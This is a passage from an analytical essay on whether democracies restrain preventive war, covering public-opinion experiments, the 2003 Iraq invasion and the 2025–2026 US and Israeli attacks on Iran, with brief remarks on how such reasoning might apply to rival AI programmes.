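The polls in these scenarios are more lopsided than most real ones. In Smetana and colleagues' study, moving from 81 per cent against nuclear use to 81 per cent in favour, a swing of 62 points, changed participants' advice by 16 to 23 points. If the effect is proportional, a more ordinary 10-point shift in public opinion would change officials' advice by about 3 to 4 points. Leaders might learn little from polls on a question that divides the public as evenly as Silverstone's did.

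Officials can also learn from the experiments what the public thinks. Researchers compared the views of 4,852 foreign policy leaders with those of 13,687 American adults in seven pairs of surveys, and found that the leaders systematically misjudged public preferences on a wide range of issues. A leader who wrongly believes that voters want an attack will feel free to order one.

A more serious difficulty is that leaders help create the opinion that is supposed to restrain them. In an experiment, everyone reads the same facts from a neutral source, and no leader tries to persuade them. Before a real attack, a government chooses which intelligence to release and how to describe the danger, while its opponents try to answer. Silverstone's survey shows how much this could matter. He asked whether a failure to find Iraqi weapons would reduce people's trust in the Bush administration's claims about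 Iran, Syria and North Korea. Conservatives and Republicans remained willing, by very large margins, to follow the administration's lead. Real polling before the attacks on Iraq and Iran includes the effects of persuasion but cannot easily separate them from other influences on opinion.

People answering a survey also know that nobody will die because of their answers. They do not see prices rise or a relative called up, and they answer only once, before the outcome of the attack is known. Their answers are therefore a better guide to the public's first reaction than to the political damage a leader would face a year later.

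No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public or officials about using force against a rival's AI programme. The nuclear results may be a poor guide to opinion on this question. Most people have some idea of what a nuclear weapon does, and Silverstone found far more willingness to use force once he named such weapons. A data centre looks much like other commercial buildings, so people asked about bombing one have to rely heavily on whoever explains why it is dangerous. An experiment could vary whether the rival's system is military or civilian, whether experts agree about the danger, and whether the alternative is a treaty or waiting.

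## The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 followed nine months of public argument. Silverstone, writing a few weeks before the invasion, called this the first time that any democracy had so openly debated and approved a preventive war. Voters, legislators, lawyers and allies could all object in advance, and many did. American officials had discussed bombing China's nuclear sites in secret, so most of the people who might have objected never had the chance.

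Iraq was far too weak to overtake the United States, but Silverstone explains that a state can have a preventive motive even if it expects only to be weakened. Since the Gulf War of 1991, American officials had argued that a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein could threaten American troops and allies in the region, which would make the United States less free to use its power there.

Prevention may not have been the officials' first motive. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, cites evidence that President Bush and his senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001, more than a year before they began arguing publicly for preventive war. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason for war because everyone could agree on it. But the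 weapons were the reason they gave Congress and the public, so the case still tests whether a democracy will accept a preventive war.

### The vote in Congress

On 10 October 2002, the House of Representatives voted by 296 to 133 to authorise Bush to use force, and the Senate followed early the next morning by 77 to 23. According to Government Executive's *House, Senate approve Iraq war resolution* (2002), 126 House Democrats voted against the resolution, more than their leaders had expected, along with six Republicans and an independent. The Democratic leader in the House, Dick Gephardt, had helped the White House with its details. In the Senate, most Democrats voted for it.

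Silverstone studied what members of Congress said in the debate. Opponents' most common reason was that they would not approve a war without an imminent threat, which is good evidence that some legislators held a norm against preventive war. Nearly all who took this view were liberals, but many other liberals voted for the war. Most supporters admitted that the threat was hard to prove and not immediate, but voted yes because they thought Iraq might one day be linked to a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction.

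A member could also vote yes without believing that war was certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Backs War on Iraq* described the votes as a victory for Bush while he was trying to build international support for disarming Iraq. But Congress attached few conditions. ProPublica's *H.J.RES.114* (2002) records that the House rejected, by 325 to 101, a motion to require the president to report on the likely effects of force on national security before using it. The Senate rejected, by 75 to 24, Senator Carl Levin's proposal to authorise force only in support of a new UN resolution.

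Congress consented to the war five months before the invasion, and before UN weapons inspectors had returned to Iraq. It did not vote again after the inspectors reported their findings.

### How support for the war grew

Kaufmann collected polls from the sixteen months before the invasion:

| Date | Supported an invasion | Supported it even without the UN or allies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | 74% | – |
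| June 2002 | – | 20% |
| August 2002 | about 50% | 45% |
| March 2003 | 66% | 55% |

Support for an invasion was highest just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then fell until the administration began campaigning for war in late August 2002. From then on it rose fairly steadily. Support for a war without the UN also increased, but mostly between June and August, before the campaign was properly under way and while overall support was still falling, so differences in the poll questions may explain part of the increase. Even so, by March 2003 most Americans no longer treated foreign approval as a condition for war.

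The administration made four main claims: that Hussein was almost impossible to deter, that he was working with al-Qaeda and had helped with the September 11 attacks, that he was close to having nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Most of the public believed them. In late 2002, between 70 and 90 per cent of Americans thought Hussein would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Depending on the poll, 45 to 66 per cent thought he had helped the September 11 attackers. The few polls that asked about invading for other purposes, such as promoting democracy or protecting oil supplies, found only small minorities in favour.

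Fear of attack therefore seems to have led a majority to support war. This fits Bernard Brodie's view that a rival's growing strength would not frighten Americans enough to make them support bold action. The administration gave them a more frightening reason by linking Iraq to the September 11 attacks.

### Why public debate did not correct the claims

Many political scientists expect democracies to avoid foolish wars because open debate in the "marketplace of ideas" exposes bad arguments. Kaufmann argues that this marketplace failed in 2002 and 2003, even though people inside and outside the government had the information to refute nearly all the administration's claims. He gives five reasons for the failure.

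First, the administration changed the question to whether Hussein might attack the United States directly. Until 2002 most experts had asked whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most thought it could. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be unusable because using them would bring "national obliteration".

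Suppose, for example, that 60 of every 100 voters prefer containing Iraq to invading it as a way of protecting the Gulf, and the other 40 prefer invading. If a president persuades 30 of the 60 that Iraq may attack American cities, and that this threat matters more, they can back an invasion without changing their minds about the Gulf. If they do, support for war rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

Kaufmann's second reason is that the White House controlled secret intelligence. Just before the votes in Congress, it released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not meant for a nuclear programme. The government declassified the dissents only in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

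Secrecy is only part of the explanation. According to the same estimate, Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States with such weapons unprovoked, and the *Washington Post* reported on 9 October, the day before the House voted, that analysts held this view. Kaufmann found that at the main hearings that summer and autumn, no member of Congress questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or an Iraqi nuclear threat.

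His third reason, the president's authority on national security, helps explain why contrary evidence had so little effect. In a Gallup poll in December 2002, 52 per cent of Americans said they trusted the administration more than the international inspectors, and 36 per cent said the reverse. The fourth reason is that the press, independent experts and the opposition party were weak critics. In one study of television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 sources in stories about Iraq were American officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans expressing doubts about the policy. The fifth reason is the fear that followed September 11.

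Four of these causes are lasting features of American politics, so Kaufmann thinks debate could fail again. Ronald Krebs disagreed in their published exchange, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Krebs gives far more weight to September 11, which he thinks led Americans to worry about what was possible rather than what was probable. He thinks most Democrats who kept quiet were not convinced by the administration but had no argument the public would accept, because nobody could rule out an Iraqi attack. If Krebs is right, the failure of debate depended on an unusual shock and need not recur.

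In *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (Duck of Minerva, 2005), the political scientist Daniel Nexon found the central argument largely persuasive but thought it risked circular reasoning, because the opposition's failure does not prove that failure was inevitable. He also suspected that some Democrats were frightened themselves.

The polls are some evidence for Kaufmann's view. If fear from September 11 had been enough, support for an invasion should not have fallen to about half within a year. Support recovered after the administration began its campaign. Krebs could answer that the campaign worked only because the attacks had made people receptive, and the polls cannot rule that out.

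Other writers put more responsibility on the Democrats. *Deception and the Iraq War*, an article in The National Interest, argues that when the opposition party accepts the official message, even voters inclined to distrust the president are likely to believe it. *Sleepwalking Democrats and American Public* claims that a real debate would have brought American opinion much closer to opinion in allied countries. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both executive power and fear as explanations, and argues that pressure to be patriotic silenced a majority that opposed the war. Many House Democrats did vote against the war, but the party's leaders in Congress did not organise them into an opposition.

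*War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of governments overstating threats when they prepare the public for sacrifice. Such overstatement makes public opinion a weaker restraint than polls taken before a campaign for war would suggest.

### Stretching the meaning of preemption

The Bush administration argued in its September 2002 National Security Strategy that the legal requirement of an imminent attack should be adapted to enemies who might strike without warning. It claimed a right to act even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. The administration called this preemption, which sounded like self-defence, but Silverstone points out that the document described preventive war. Bush had adopted a policy that Truman publicly rejected.

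The strategy also aimed to dissuade potential adversaries from building up their forces in the hope of "surpassing, or equaling, the power of the United States". This goal is close to Levy's definition of the preventive motive and has no necessary connection with terrorism.

The administration still went to the United Nations, partly because Britain needed it to. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of serious consequences but did not expressly authorise force. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its chance. They needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. They still lacked nine votes when President Jacques Chirac said on 10 March that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. They abandoned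 the resolution on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

Going to the UN gave inspectors nearly four months in Iraq, but it may not have delayed the war by that long, since the United States spent the same period moving troops to the Gulf. Failure to win the second resolution did not delay the invasion.

### The British Attorney General

Among the invading states, Britain came closest to being stopped by international law. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had to advise whether the war was lawful, and he told the government that international law allowed preemptive force only against an imminent attack. Britain therefore could not rely on Bush's doctrine. Its legal case rested on the Security Council's 1990 authorisation of force against Iraq, which British lawyers argued could revive if Iraq broke the terms of the 1991 ceasefire.

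Goldsmith changed his view on whether going to war required a further decision by the Security Council. In a draft of 14 January 2003, he concluded that Resolution 1441 did not permit force without one. He later discussed the resolution's history with American officials in Washington. On 7 March, he advised that there was a reasonable case for going to war without another resolution, but that getting one would be the safest legal course and that a court might disagree with him.

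Goldsmith's advice of 7 March was not clear enough for the head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, who wanted an assurance that his troops would be acting lawfully. By 13 March Goldsmith had decided that the better view was that war would be lawful. Four days later he gave Parliament a short answer that left out his earlier doubts. The Cabinet had not seen the 7 March advice. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the war would be unlawful.

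Boyce's request shows that the law had some force, because a clear "no" from Goldsmith might well have kept British troops out. But this restraint depended on one official, appointed by the prime minister, who had to decide when British troops were already in the Gulf.

### What allies could withhold

German voters rewarded opposition to the war before it began, narrowly re-electing Chancellor Gerhard Schröder in September 2002 after he campaigned against taking part. Germany and France then opposed the war throughout the winter. Their opposition denied the United States UN approval and two capable partners, but nothing essential for the invasion. Germany still let American forces use its airspace and their bases in the country, which German soldiers helped guard.

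The United States had a narrower coalition in 2003 than in the Gulf War of 1991, which probably made the war more expensive for it. Foreign governments had paid most of the American bill for the 1991 war, but in 2003 the United States had to pay for most of the war and the occupation itself.

The American plan needed Turkey's permission for a division to invade Iraq from the north through Turkish territory, and Washington offered billions of dollars in aid in return. The Turkish public overwhelmingly opposed the war. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of admitting up to 62,000 American troops, with 19 members abstaining. The motion failed because it needed 267 votes, a majority of all members present. Dozens of members of the governing party had refused to support it.

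The vote blocked the northern front. Ships carrying the US Army 4th Infantry Division's equipment had been waiting off the Turkish coast and had to sail through the Suez Canal to Kuwait. The division joined the campaign only in April, after American troops had taken Baghdad. In its place, the United States used special forces alongside Kurdish fighters and dropped about 1,000 paratroopers into northern Iraq. Turkey did open its airspace to American aircraft on 20 March.

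American commanders thus lost the northern route through Turkey, but the invasion went ahead. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later blamed part of the insurgency on the lack of a northern force, which he said had let more of Hussein's supporters escape. But he had an interest in blaming Turkey rather than his own planning, and the United States had too few troops to control the country in any case.

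British members of parliament voted on the war on 18 March, two days before the invasion. British prime ministers can legally go to war without a vote, but Tony Blair held one because so many in his own Labour Party objected. An amendment stating that the case for war had not yet been made failed by 396 votes to 217, with 139 Labour members supporting it. Parliament then approved the war by 412 to 149, with most of the opposition Conservatives supporting Blair.

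A defeat would probably have ended Blair's premiership and kept some 45,000 British troops out of the war, but it would not have stopped the United States. A week earlier, Rumsfeld had embarrassed Blair by saying publicly, and probably correctly, that American forces could go ahead without Britain if necessary.

### Attacking a country that is not arming

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the war differently. In their theory, a strong state may attack a weak one that has no weapons programme, even if the strong state's leaders are rational and nobody manipulates public debate.

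They observe that most large, rapid power shifts come from decisions to arm. If a strong state could see every such decision, it could deter its rivals from arming by threatening to attack any that started. But if a programme can be hidden, a weak state may hope to finish it before anyone notices. The strong state knows this, so finding no evidence of a programme does not fully reassure it.

Suppose the strong state loses 10 by attacking, which always stops the programme, and 100 if a hidden programme succeeds. If *p* is the chance that the target is arming, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*, so attacking is better whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. When *p* is just over 10 per cent, almost nine in ten attacks would hit a country with no programme. If the state lost only 5 by attacking, an attack would be worthwhile when *p* was just over 5 per cent, and about nineteen in twenty attacks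 at that level would be mistaken.

Debs and Monteiro show that the target's own choices produce the same pattern. When a strong state would lose little by attacking, the weak state has more reason to fear an attack and arms less often. The attacks that still happen are then more likely to hit a state that is not arming. The United States expected a quick victory over Iraq, which had hidden weapons work before 1991 and obstructed inspectors afterwards.

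Regime type has little role in this theory, since a dictator could make the same calculation. Democracy could still matter through the political penalty *k*. If *k* is 20, the leader loses 30 in all by attacking, and should attack only if the chance that the target is arming is at least 30 per cent. But the American public in 2003 was frightened enough to support the war, so *k* was probably too low before the invasion to raise this threshold much.

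The inspectors' findings are the main difficulty for Debs and Monteiro's argument. By 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. It had also said that intrusive inspections could detect one even without Iraq's full cooperation. If uncertainty had driven the decision, these findings should have made officials hesitate, but Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that the agency's head was wrong.

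Chemical and biological programmes are easier to hide than nuclear ones, and Kaufmann accepts that nobody could be certain before the war that Iraq had none. A defender of the theory could add that after September 11 officials feared an attack so much that even slight doubt about Iraq's weapons was enough reason for war. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because some doubt always remains. Evidence that officials already wanted to remove Hussein in early 2001 suggests that they used the uncertainty more to justify the war than to decide on it.

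The theory may be more useful for AI than for Iraq. Developers can use the same chips for civilian and military systems, so a government may find it very hard to prove to a rival that it is not building something dangerous.

### Penalties after the invasion

Voters rewarded Bush in the only national election between the vote in Congress and the invasion. In November 2002 his party gained seats in both houses, although a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

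Public approval of Bush's handling of the war fell from 71 per cent in March 2003 to between 41 and 46 per cent in April 2004. By then American searches had found no weapons of mass destruction, but 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had had them before the war, and 55 per cent thought the invasion had been right. Kaufmann therefore attributes the fall mainly to armed resistance in Iraq and growing American casualties. Voters seem to have been punishing Bush because the war was going badly. The risk of such a reaction would have worried him little in early 2003, when his officials were promising a short and cheap occupation.

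Bush won re-election in November 2004. Republicans lost both houses of Congress two years later, and Rumsfeld left office, but Bush responded in January 2007 by sending more troops to Iraq. Blair won the May 2005 election with a much smaller majority and resigned in 2007. In Spain, the governing party lost power in March 2004, three days after bombs on Madrid trains killed more than 190 people. The Iraq war was unpopular there, but many voters were also angry that the government had blamed the bombing on Basque separatists, so it is hard to tell how much the war contributed to the defeat.

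All these penalties came too late to restrain the leaders who invaded Iraq, though they may have restrained later ones. Kaufmann wrote in 2004 that a lasting public reluctance to fight abroad would count in favour of the marketplace of ideas. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion for military action there, and many members cited Iraq. President Obama then asked Congress to authorise a strike but dropped the request when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The strike would have punished a past attack, so these events are only indirect evidence of how either legislature would have treated another preventive war.

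## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Israel, both democracies, attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Israel attacked first in 2025, and the two countries attacked together in 2026. Both gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason. President Donald Trump did not ask Congress for authority either time, whereas Congress had authorised the Iraq war before it began.

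### The two campaigns

Iran has long denied that it wants nuclear weapons. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the agreed limits. Israel tried for years to slow Iran's nuclear programme through sabotage and by killing Iranian scientists, then turned to open attack.

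Israel began bombing Iranian military and nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June and then pressed Israel into a ceasefire, which ended the fighting after twelve days.

The second campaign also began during negotiations. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli forces struck targets across Iran. The two governments reportedly changed their plans so they could hit a meeting of Iranian leaders in Tehran (Anderson 2026, *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*). The attack killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior security officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at several Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which drove up global energy prices.

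A ceasefire began on 7 April. When talks failed, the United States blockaded Iran's ports, and in June the two sides signed a 60-day memorandum to end the war. Fighting resumed within weeks, and by 23 July American aircraft had bombed Iran for twelve days in a row. The memorandum expired on 17 August, and Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) found no sign of a lasting settlement.

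By early December, large American strikes had stopped but the blockade continued. Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade for as long as necessary, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade. The war had by then killed more than 3,400 people in Iran and at least 23 American troops, according to *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* from Common Dreams, an outlet that opposes the war.

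### Do the attacks count as preventive?

The American attack of June 2025 closely fits the definition of a preventive strike. It was limited to three sites and was meant to keep Iran from gaining a capability it did not yet have. Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, had told Congress that spring that the intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. According to Good Authority, a political science site, when reporters in June reminded Trump of her testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said."

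Israel's campaign that month was much larger. The Israeli government argued that Iran had rapidly accelerated its nuclear and missile programmes, and that the threat to Israel's existence was imminent enough to justify self-defence. Its case had gained some support on 12 June, when the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors for the first time in twenty years. But a breach of inspection rules is not evidence of a coming attack. The campaign was preventive, because Israel was trying to stop Iran from becoming able to attack it with nuclear weapons later.

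The 2026 war is harder to classify, because Iran was weaker than it had been a year earlier. Israel and the United States had said that the June strikes severely damaged Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and the intelligence agencies had reportedly concluded that Iran had not decided to resume work on a weapon. A state can still have a preventive motive against a weakened rival if it expects the rival to rebuild. When the war began, Trump and the Israeli military pointed to renewed Iranian work on missiles and nuclear technology.

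But Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also repeatedly called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Trump had other grievances, including Iran's support for armed groups and its killing of protesters that winter. Removing a hostile government can serve a preventive aim, as Israel's planners may have intended with Nasser in 1956, or be an aim in itself. Prevention was probably the main official reason in 2026, but the evidence that it was the real one is weaker than for 2025.

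The first attack destroyed equipment but also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme, which may have made the second attack more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a strong state attacks when it cannot rule out a hidden programme. After June 2025 Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed facilities. By February 2026 the IAEA could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enrichment or what had happened to its uranium stockpile, though it had found no evidence that Iran was making a weapon.

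It may also have lowered what American leaders expected to lose by attacking again, because they had come through June 2025 with little harm. In the same theory, a smaller expected loss makes an attack worthwhile even when a hidden programme is less likely. This is an inference from the order of events, and no record of the president's reasoning confirms it. If he thought this way, he badly misjudged the second war.

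Schweller's defenders could exclude Iran as a weak opponent, as they could Iraq, but they could not easily exclude the 2026 war as too small. Their remaining defence is that a war was already under way in February 2026, so nobody started one then. The American government made the same argument.

### Whose attack was imminent?

At first American officials spoke as if they were pre-empting an Iranian attack. Trump said he was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime" without saying what the threats were. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the operation pre-emptive. Days earlier, Trump had told Congress that Iran was developing missiles that could reach the United States, although American intelligence analysts thought this would take until 2035.

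A few days into the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a more specific account. He said that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran "would immediately come after us." On this account, the United States was preempting Iran's retaliation for an attack that a US ally was about to make.

If that counts as self-defence, any two allies can make a preventive war count as preemptive by letting one of them plan to attack first. Anderson thinks this justification is hard to reconcile even with American lawyers' usual loose interpretation of imminence. It is also doubtful as a description of what happened, because Netanyahu had lobbied Trump for a joint attack, the two militaries had planned it together, and the United States had shown in June 2025 that it could make Israel stop.

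Rubio's account counts against Vagts's view that coalitions are poorly suited to preventive war. In his account, one partner's determination to attack gave the other a reason to join. Britain and France encouraged Israel in the same way in 1956.

### The case that the war had never ended

The U.S. government later dropped the claim of imminence. The State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published the fullest official defence of the war, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), on 21 April, 52 days after the bombing began.

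Rubinstein argued that Iran had been attacking Americans for decades, directly and through militias it armed and sometimes directed. He counted well over 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. Iran had also fired large numbers of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. He concluded that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict by June 2025, and that the United States could lawfully join at Israel's request.

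Rubinstein then argued that the ceasefire of June 2025 did not end this conflict. He used the test of the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which an armed conflict ends only when military operations have stopped with some stability and permanence. All the parties had kept preparing for more fighting in case diplomacy failed. In his view, the attack of February 2026 therefore resumed the fighting, and the United States did not need to show that an Iranian attack was imminent. He claimed that it also did not need to show again that force was necessary and proportionate, although he thought it was both.

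Part of this is widely accepted. Anderson agrees that a state in a continuing armed conflict need not wait for a new attack before each operation. If Rubinstein is right about the facts, the February attack also was not a preventive war in Levy's sense, because it escalated an existing war instead of starting one. The claim about democracies would then hold, but only technically, because the reason for escalating would still have been preventive.

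*On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, an article in Just Security, makes several objections to the memorandum. Rubinstein wrote in the memorandum that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June 2025 war, and that October the State Department listed it among the conflicts he had ended.

The article's more basic objection is that he mixed up the rules for how to fight with the rules for when a state may fight. Under the rules for how to fight, an armed conflict can exist as soon as one side captures a single soldier, so that the prisoner has legal protection. But the existence of an armed conflict does not by itself entitle either side to bomb the other. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, and hardly anyone thinks this made Russia's full invasion lawful.

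Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan. Egan had said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before every action, but he did not say that it could stop considering whether force was necessary. Under an official American framework published the same year, it still had to. Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. Iran's barrages of 2024 had each followed Israeli attacks, including one on an Iranian government building in Damascus.

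The argument that the attack was part of a continuing conflict is more persuasive for Israel in June 2025 than for the United States in February 2026. Both attacks followed seven or eight months without major direct fighting, but Israel and Iran had exchanged heavy direct fire in 2024 with no agreement to stop. Before the American attack, there had been a ceasefire, the American president had called the war over, and talks were under way that Omani mediators expected to continue the following week.

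Rubinstein also made a preventive argument in a footnote, writing that a state facing a hostile power cannot be required to wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch, because its last effective chance to defend itself comes before its enemy has the weapon. In 2006 RAND described this loosening of the legal standard as a proposal without wide acceptance. Twenty years later Rubinstein, the American government's chief international lawyer, endorsed something very close to it, while saying that his case did not depend on it.

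The United States had taken the opposite view of Osirak in 1981, when it told the Security Council that one state's ability to destroy another was not enough to justify defensive force. A rule that allows a state to attack at its last good chance could also apply to an AI programme. A government could claim that its last good chance to attack comes before a rival's system works, when there may be little evidence of what the system will do.

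Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury/Operation Roaring Lion* lists a letter criticising the war's legality, signed by more than 100 international law experts, and a response by four former senior American advisers on the law of war. Outside the United States and Israel, the dominant legal view is narrower than Rubinstein's. The International Court of Justice and many scholars would allow force in self-defence only against an attack that is under way or about to happen, and only to stop it.

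This disagreement had little direct effect on Trump. His administration holds that a president's domestic authority to use force does not depend on the UN Charter. On that view, a president can break international law without breaking American law, and no American official has a duty to stop him.

### How American war powers law works now

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have claimed that they can order smaller operations without congressional approval. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, holds that such an operation must serve an important national interest and that its expected nature, scope and duration must fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. The office does not appear to have published an opinion on Iran.

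Defenders of both attacks relied on this practice. *Trump Didn't Need Congressional Approval for Iran Strike*, in the conservative Daily Signal, justified the June 2025 strikes by citing Barack Obama's bombing of Libya in 2011 and Trump's strikes on Syria in 2018. Turley (2026), writing on the day the second war began, said that precedent favoured the president, though he sympathised with people who think such attacks need a declaration of war. The argument is fairly strong for one night of bombing in 2025, but much weaker for a campaign that opened by killing a head of state and that the administration expected to last for weeks.

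Congress tried to limit presidential wars in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorises the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of that report, or 90 in some circumstances. Trump reported to Congress on 2 March 2026, so the 60-day deadline fell on 1 May.

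On 1 May he told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April. This contradicted the State Department's position ten days earlier, when Rubinstein argued that a ceasefire does not end a conflict. The administration's argument under international law required the war to have continued without a break. Under domestic law the administration needed the war to have stopped, because if the fighting had continued since June 2025, the 60 days would have run out before the February attack.

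Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* disputes the claim that hostilities had ended. The Navy was still enforcing a blockade, which American law has long treated as an act of war. On 19 April a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. Four days after Trump's letter, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

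Other presidents have used similar methods. In 1987 and 1988 Ronald Reagan treated months of clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents, each with its own report to Congress and its own 60-day limit under the War Powers Resolution. In 2011 Obama's lawyers argued that bombing Libya no longer amounted to "hostilities" under the resolution, partly because American forces faced little danger.

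Trump's officials extended Obama's argument in November 2025 to defend strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. One official told the *Washington Post* that the law was about putting American troops in danger, and that drones were carrying out most of the strikes. If fighting counts as hostilities only when it endangers Americans, the 60-day limit would not apply to a war fought mainly by drones or cyberattack. A country with a large AI lead might be able to fight that way.

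### The votes in Congress

The 1973 law also allowed both houses to order troops home by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out vetoes of this kind by Congress in *Chadha*, so most lawyers now think such an order has no force. Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. Although the Constitution requires a majority to start a war, in practice Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end one that a president has started alone.

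The Senate had already rejected a resolution on Iran by 47 votes to 53 on 27 June 2025, after the strikes were over. Members of Congress then forced many more votes during the 2026 war:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For limiting or ending the war | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Senate | 47 | 53 |
| April | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| May | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| Early June | House | 215 | 208 |
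| 16 June | Senate | 47 | 48 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| November, after the elections | Senate | 48 | 51 |

Party loyalty explains most of these results. In the first Senate vote, only the Republican Rand Paul, who voted for the resolution, and the Democrat John Fetterman, who voted against it, crossed party lines, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). The House rejected a resolution the next day. Eight weeks into the war, Paul and Fetterman were still the only senators crossing party lines, according to CBS News' *Senate defeats Democrats' 5th attempt to limit Trump's war powers in Iran*.

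The 60-day deadline seems to have swayed a few Republicans. In the first vote after the deadline passed, two more Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, supported a resolution. Murkowski cited the deadline as a concern (Ahmadi 2026, *John Fetterman rejects setting limits on Trump’s Iran war powers*). Bill Cassidy had joined them by the 16 June vote (CBS News, *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers*).

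A week later the Senate approved the concurrent resolution that the House had passed earlier in the month. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Passes Iran War Powers Resolution amid Divided Senate Votes* notes that the absence of two Republicans helped it pass. Both houses had now told the president to withdraw from the war, but Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) explains that the measure was not binding and would not go to him for signature. The White House ignored it. Supporters had 215 votes in the House and 50 in the Senate, but with the same members voting, they would have needed 282 and 66 to override a veto of a binding measure.

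The majority then weakened. Cassidy opposed a later resolution after the White House briefed him, and another attempt in July failed by a single vote, 49 to 50, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate blocks another Democratic Iran war powers push* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House votes to limit Trump on Iran* (2026) reports that the votes of 23 July took place after Iranian attacks had killed American troops and while Trump was promising to retaliate. A war is harder to oppose once soldiers are dying in it than before it starts. Senator Tim Sheehy, for example, argued that a vote to withdraw would send the wrong message to the troops.

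Courts have not restrained the war either. In September an Iranian-American group, NIAC Action, asked a federal court to declare the war unconstitutional. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reports that the case is unlikely to succeed because judges have usually held that war powers disputes belong to the elected branches, or that plaintiffs cannot show a direct injury of their own. The group hoped to show such an injury through its members' relatives in Iran, and eight Iranians who had lost family members joined the case in November.

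### Public opinion and the midterm elections

Trump fought the 2026 war against the wishes of most Americans. In a *Washington Post*-Ipsos poll in July, nearly 70 per cent of respondents said it was not "worth fighting". Polls after the June 2025 strikes had also generally found that more Americans opposed them than supported them.

The wording of the July question makes it a poor test of whether Americans object to preventive war. Respondents were judging a war that had already killed 18 American service members and raised food and energy prices. In 2003, Silverstone's respondents were almost evenly split over using force against an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons. The difference between his result and the July poll is probably due partly to those deaths and price increases, and partly to how people felt about Trump.

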